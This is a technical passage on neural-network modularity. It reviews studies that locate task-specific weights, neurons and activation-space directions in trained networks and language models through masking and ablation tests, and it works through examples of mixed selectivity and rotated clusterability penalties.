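In *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020, presented at a conference in 2021), Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber searched trained networks for the individual weights that a subtask needs. They searched for weights instead of neurons because two subtasks can share a neuron without sharing a computation. The neuron may only pass signals on, while different weights perform the computation for each subtask.

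The method first freezes the trained weights and gives each one a switch, whose probability of being on starts at 0.9. It then runs the network on examples of the subtask, turning switches on and off at random according to these probabilities, and adjusts the probabilities by gradient descent. An extra penalty lowers all the probabilities, so a weight tends to stay on only if the subtask needs it. The final set of switches, called a mask, keeps every weight whose probability is above one half. The switches have no intermediate settings, because a mask that could rescale the weights might build a new function instead of finding an existing one.

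With a mask, researchers can run keep-only and switch-off tests on weights instead of clusters.

In one experiment, a network learned to add and multiply two-digit numbers, giving the last two digits of the result. The masks for the two operations shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers. Some of the low overlap arose because multiplication needed about 3.8 times as many weights as addition, so even if it used every weight that addition used, the shared weights would be only 26 percent of those in use. With the addition mask, a feedforward network (one without recurrent connections) usually added the numbers even when the input told it to multiply. A recurrent network mostly gave invalid answers, which suggests that its two operations were more entangled.

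Other networks had to compute two sums, a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each. One adder could have computed both sums, and Csordás and colleagues gave the feedforward network one pair of numbers at a time to make this sharing possible, but the networks learned addition twice. The table shows the accuracy on each sum, where chance is 1 percent.

| Network | Weights in use | First sum | Second sum |
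|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | Only those for the first sum | 100% | 1% |
| Feedforward | All except those for the first sum | 20% | 94% |
| Recurrent | Only those for the first sum | 100% | 1% |
| Recurrent | All except those for the first sum | 2% | 100% |

The masks for the second sum gave the reverse pattern, so the two parts show a double dissociation even though they perform the same operation. A network can therefore pass the strictest test of separation when its parts differ only in which inputs they process. Csordás and colleagues concluded that sharing depends more on the locations of the inputs and outputs than on the similarity of the functions. This fits Béna and Goodman's finding that clusters specialized much more when each received its own image.

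The masks also showed specialization by label. On CIFAR-10, Csordás and colleagues trained one mask on all ten classes and ten more on nine classes each, leaving out a different class each time. They held the output layer's mask fixed so that accuracy on the missing class could not drop just because its output was disconnected. Accuracy on the missing class still dropped sharply, while accuracy on the others hardly changed. This happened in a small convolutional network and in ResNet-110, a much deeper one.

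Without the weights specific to airplanes, the network tended to label airplanes as birds or ships, which also often appear against blue backgrounds. Golechha and colleagues found the same three labels together in one cluster of their penalized classifier. A network doesn't need a clusterability penalty to develop features that link these labels. However, the masks don't show whether the weights for a class are connected, so those weights might be scattered across many neurons.

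### Task-specific neurons in pretrained transformers

Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024), in *Modularity in Transformers*, looked for task-specific neurons in the fully connected layers of two transformers, the image classifier ViT and the language model Mistral 7B. They scored each neuron by dividing its average absolute activity on one topic by its average on a broad reference dataset. (They print this ratio upside down, which would select the neurons that respond least to the topic.) They then deleted the highest-scoring neurons until accuracy on the topic fell by a chosen amount, which was 20 percent for Mistral. The deleted sets averaged 3.4 percent of Mistral's neurons and 12.5 percent of ViT's.

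The table shows Mistral's accuracy at predicting the next word on five datasets after these deletions, as a percentage of its original accuracy. "Code" and "GitHub" are collections of computer programs.

| Deleted neurons | Physics | Chemistry | Biology | Code | GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 79 | 96 | 98 | 99 | 99 |
| Chemistry | 98 | 79 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Biology | 98 | 96 | 78 | 100 | 99 |
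| Code | 96 | 98 | 99 | 78 | 80 |
| GitHub | 98 | 98 | 100 | 81 | 79 |

The three sciences depended on largely separate neurons, while the two collections of programs depended on shared ones. By contrast, Gemma's four clusters hardly specialized on chemistry topics. Those topics were narrower, but the studies also chose neurons differently. Pochinkov and colleagues selected a few percent of the neurons based on what those neurons responded to, whereas Golechha and colleagues divided the neurons without considering their responses.

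The method sometimes selected the wrong neurons. Deleting the neurons it selected for philosophy papers reduced accuracy on European Parliament proceedings to 44 percent of the original, while deleting those it selected for the proceedings reduced that accuracy only to 78 percent. This may be because both collections contain text in several languages.

Pochinkov and colleagues also ranked the neurons of one untrained, randomly weighted copy of each model and compared which topics shared neurons. The overlaps resembled those in the trained model, but training changed them somewhat. For example, it increased the overlap between two categories of vehicles that had shared few neurons in the untrained copy.

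They interpret the resemblance as support for the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a network's random starting weights already contain useful smaller networks. But the untrained copies were not the starting points of the trained models, so the comparison can't show this. A simpler explanation is that similar inputs produce similar activity even when they pass through random weights. If so, the overlap between "task-specific" neurons comes partly from the data, and any claim that it was learned requires an untrained network as a control.

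They also grouped the neurons in each layer by the similarity of their incoming weights, into 96 groups for ViT and 128 for Mistral. These groups matched the task-specific neurons better in the early and late layers than in the middle ones. This is some evidence that a neuron's weights can indicate its function. But neurons with similar incoming weights respond to similar inputs by construction, and a clusterability penalty doesn't require the neurons in a cluster to have similar weights.

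### Language and reasoning in large language models

In a much larger study, Han, Andreas and colleagues (*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, 2026) tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families. The 46 tasks covered four domains that neuroscientists associate with different networks in the human brain. Eight tasks tested language, 20 formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), nine physical reasoning and nine social reasoning.

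Each problem came with a slightly altered version that had a different answer, such as "The keys" and "The key", which need "are" and "is". The researchers scored each neuron in the fully connected parts by

$$\text{score}_i = (z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{altered}})\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{M}}{\partial z_i}$$

Here $z_i$ is the neuron's activity, and $\mathcal{M}$ measures how strongly the model prefers the original answer to the altered one. A neuron scores highly only if it responds differently to the two versions and that difference affects the answer.

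For every task, they took the highest-scoring 0.1 percent of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. They measured overlap as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. It averaged 12.9 percent for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0 percent for tasks in different domains, which means two tasks shared about 23 percent of their neurons within a domain and about 6 percent across domains. Even the cross-domain figure is far above chance, since two random sets of this size would share only 0.1 percent.

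The researchers then had the model work on one task while they replaced the activations of another task's neurons with their values on the altered problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when both tasks were in the same domain and 2.5 points when they were in different domains.

The size of the effect depends on the kind of intervention. The altered values push the model towards a wrong answer, whereas an ordinary switch-off test only removes information. The table gives the average accuracy losses, in percentage points, that Han and colleagues found with each method in Qwen2.5-32B.

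| Domain of the chosen neurons | Altered values: same domain | Altered values: other domains | Switched off: same domain | Switched off: other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 0.4 | 8.5 | 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 2.7 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

Switching the neurons off was still selective but did much less damage, so the models could evidently solve most problems without the neurons that scored highest on a related task. Social reasoning had the weakest separation, and its difference in the intervention test was not statistically significant across the six models.

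Selectivity also fell as the researchers included more neurons. Overlap within domains was 5.4 times the overlap between domains for the top 0.05 percent of neurons, but only 1.4 times for the top 5 percent. The specialized neurons are therefore a very small part of the network, and most neurons that contribute to one task also contribute to others.

The controls rule out some alternative explanations. GPT-2 small solved most of the language problems but failed in the other three domains, and it showed little grouping outside the language tasks. Similarity in the questions' wording and meaning also didn't explain the whole pattern. But Han and colleagues did not test an untrained network, and GPT-2 is a poor substitute for checking the effect of question format because it often gave the same answer to both versions of a problem, which would have left the scores little to measure. Seven of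 the nine physical tasks used the same template with two worked examples, which might make them share neurons regardless of content. Rewriting those tasks in several formats would test this.

### Two neurons with mixed selectivity

These studies looked for specialized neurons or weights. A network can also keep two functions separate without dedicating any neuron to either, when its neurons have mixed selectivity like those that carried a sum and a difference in the earlier two-variable example.

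Suppose a layer has two neurons, whose activity can be negative, and carries two independent signals, a and b. Each signal is either 1 or −1. Task A is to report a, and task B is to report b. The neurons' activities are

$$h_1 = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad h_2 = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}}$$

and the output layer recovers the signals by

$$a = \frac{h_1+h_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad b = \frac{h_2-h_1}{\sqrt{2}}$$

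If we plot the activity as a point with coordinates $h_1$ and $h_2$, signal a moves the point along one diagonal and signal b moves it along the other. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees lines them up with these diagonals.

If neuron 1 is off, the output layer's values for a and b both become $(a+b)/2$. This is correct for both tasks when the signals are equal. When they differ, the value is 0 and the network's answers are right only half the time, so overall accuracy is 75 percent on each task. Switching off neuron 2 also reduces accuracy to 75 percent, but the errors occur when the signals are equal.

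An experimenter can also switch off a direction. If both signals are 1, the activities are 0 and 1.41. The part of this activity along a's diagonal is 0.71 in each neuron. Subtracting it leaves −0.71 and 0.71, from which the output layer still recovers b = 1 but gets 0 for a.

| Switched off | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 75% | 75% |
| Neuron 2 | 75% | 75% |
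| Direction of a | 50% | 100% |
| Direction of b | 100% | 50% |

There is a perfect double dissociation between the directions but none between the two neurons, which can be divided into two groups in only one way. The neuron-to-output weights don't show the separation either, because C is 0.5, as it was for the mixed neurons in the two-variable example.

### Switching off directions

Saha and colleagues developed a way to find such directions in real networks. They multiply a layer's activity h by a matrix Q to get a new list of numbers, z = Qh, and divide this list into a part for function A, a part for function B and a remainder. In recurrent networks, they train Q so that a simple readout can perform each task from its own part alone. Then, at every time step, they set one part to zero, convert the list back into neuron activities and let the network continue.

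They compared three kinds of matrix. A permutation only reorders the neurons, so it tests whether some division of the neurons separates the functions. A rotation can also separate functions that lie along perpendicular directions. A general invertible matrix can also stretch and skew the axes, so the directions don't have to be perpendicular.

Their score for a double dissociation is the smaller of the two intended accuracy losses minus the larger of the two unintended ones, with a minimum of 0. In the two-neuron example, the directions score 0.5 and the neurons score 0.

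One set of networks received noisy evidence about motion and colour, with a cue indicating which to report. The intact networks were about 87 percent accurate on both. Switching off the motion directions reduced accuracy to 51 percent on motion and 84 percent on colour. Switching off the colour directions reduced it to 56 percent on colour and 85 percent on motion. The intended losses were about 36 and 31 points and the unintended ones about 4 and 3, so the score is roughly 0.31 − 0.04, or about 0.28.

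Other networks learned 11 cognitive tasks. Saha and colleagues compared two tasks that have little in common: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and choosing the stronger of two stimuli. They trained networks with two activation functions, which determine how a neuron turns its summed input into activity. Softplus keeps activity positive, while tanh allows any value between −1 and 1.

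| Tasks | Activation function | Groups of neurons | Rotation | General invertible matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite direction and stronger stimulus | Softplus | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Opposite direction and stronger stimulus | Tanh | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Motion and colour | Tanh | Near 0 | Near 0 | 0.28 |

A learned permutation raised the score of the tanh network on the 11 tasks only from 0.00 to 0.08. The comparison between softplus and tanh fits the energy theory of Dorrell and colleagues, in which using separate neurons saves energy only because activity can't be negative.

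Several controls suggest that the flexible matrix didn't create a separation that the network lacks. In the motion and colour networks, random matrices with the same amount of stretching scored about 0.001, and matrices trained on shuffled answers scored 0.01. The method also scored low, as it should, when one of the two tasks included all or most of the other's computation, with a best score of 0.05 under any setting.

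The switch-off test is necessary because a direction can carry information that the network doesn't depend on. The researchers found the single direction that best tracked the motion evidence and the one that best tracked the colour evidence. These directions accounted for about 77 percent of the variation in the evidence, yet switching either one off changed accuracy by less than half a point.

In image and language models, Saha and colleagues looked for inputs whose activity was similar within each part of z. Their abstract describes the results as ablations, but they did not run switch-off tests on these models. When they could only regroup neurons in the image model Swin-Base, the part for artistic style retrieved images in the same style 1.1 times as often as the part for content did. With a general invertible matrix, it retrieved them 16 times as often. In GPT-2 XL, an invertible matrix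 separated grammar from meaning well, but regrouping neurons did not separate them at all. ResNet image classifiers showed little separation with any kind of matrix. These tests show how the models represent their inputs, but not which directions the models use.

### Specialization that neuron clusters can miss

Testing every possible cluster of neurons could still fail to separate two functions if they lie along directions that mix the same neurons. Gemma may therefore have separate functions even though those four clusters hardly specialized.

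Han and colleagues' results suggest another way that clusters can fail to specialize even when individual neurons do. If an experimenter divided one of their models into four equal clusters at random, each cluster would contain about a quarter of the neurons specialized for each task, as in the earlier example of a topic that depends on 100 scattered neurons.

These findings support part of the localization hypothesis, which is that arbitrary clusters look specialized when a few neurons carry each feature. Neuron groups separated two tasks in the softplus network but not in the tanh network, so whether neuron clusters show specialization can depend on how a network distributes its functions. But Saha and colleagues chose the groups by function, so they did not test arbitrary clusters. The hypothesis also needs a more exact definition of "localized". A function confined to 0.1 percent of a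 large model is localized in one sense, but it involves far too many neurons to fall into one arbitrary cluster by chance.

None of these studies measured localization in the two networks the hypothesis was meant to explain. An experimenter should silence neurons one at a time and also search both networks for directions in activation space, because a topic that appears to need thousands of neurons may depend on only a few directions.

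### A penalty on rotated clusters

If functions lie along directions, one could define clusters as groups of directions and penalize the connections between them. The clusterability score would then apply to the weight matrix after a rotation of its inputs and another of its outputs. But a high score would mean nothing if the rotations were unrestricted. Take the matrix

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

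with one input and one output in each cluster. Its score is 8/10, or 0.8. Rotating the inputs and the outputs by 45 degrees turns it into

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

which has a score of 1, although the layer still computes the same function. A standard result in linear algebra, the singular value decomposition, guarantees that suitable rotations (sometimes combined with a reflection) exist for every matrix. Every layer could therefore score 1 without any training.

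One restriction would be to use the same directions for a layer's output as for the next layer's input. Even then, the activation function could mix the clusters, because it acts on each neuron separately. In the two-neuron example, if the neurons pass on only positive values and a is −1, neither neuron's activity is above 0, whatever b is, so the layer passes on nothing and b is lost. Whether b gets through therefore depends on a, even though the two signals started out in separate directions.

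A high score would therefore not be enough to show that a penalty on rotated clusters makes them specialize. Researchers would also need to find the directions using one set of examples, switch off each cluster's directions on another set, and check that this affected only that cluster's function. They would have to search for directions just as thoroughly in a control network. The tanh network of Saha and colleagues scored 0.47 on two unrelated tasks without a clusterability penalty, so a penalized version would have to score clearly higher across several random starts.
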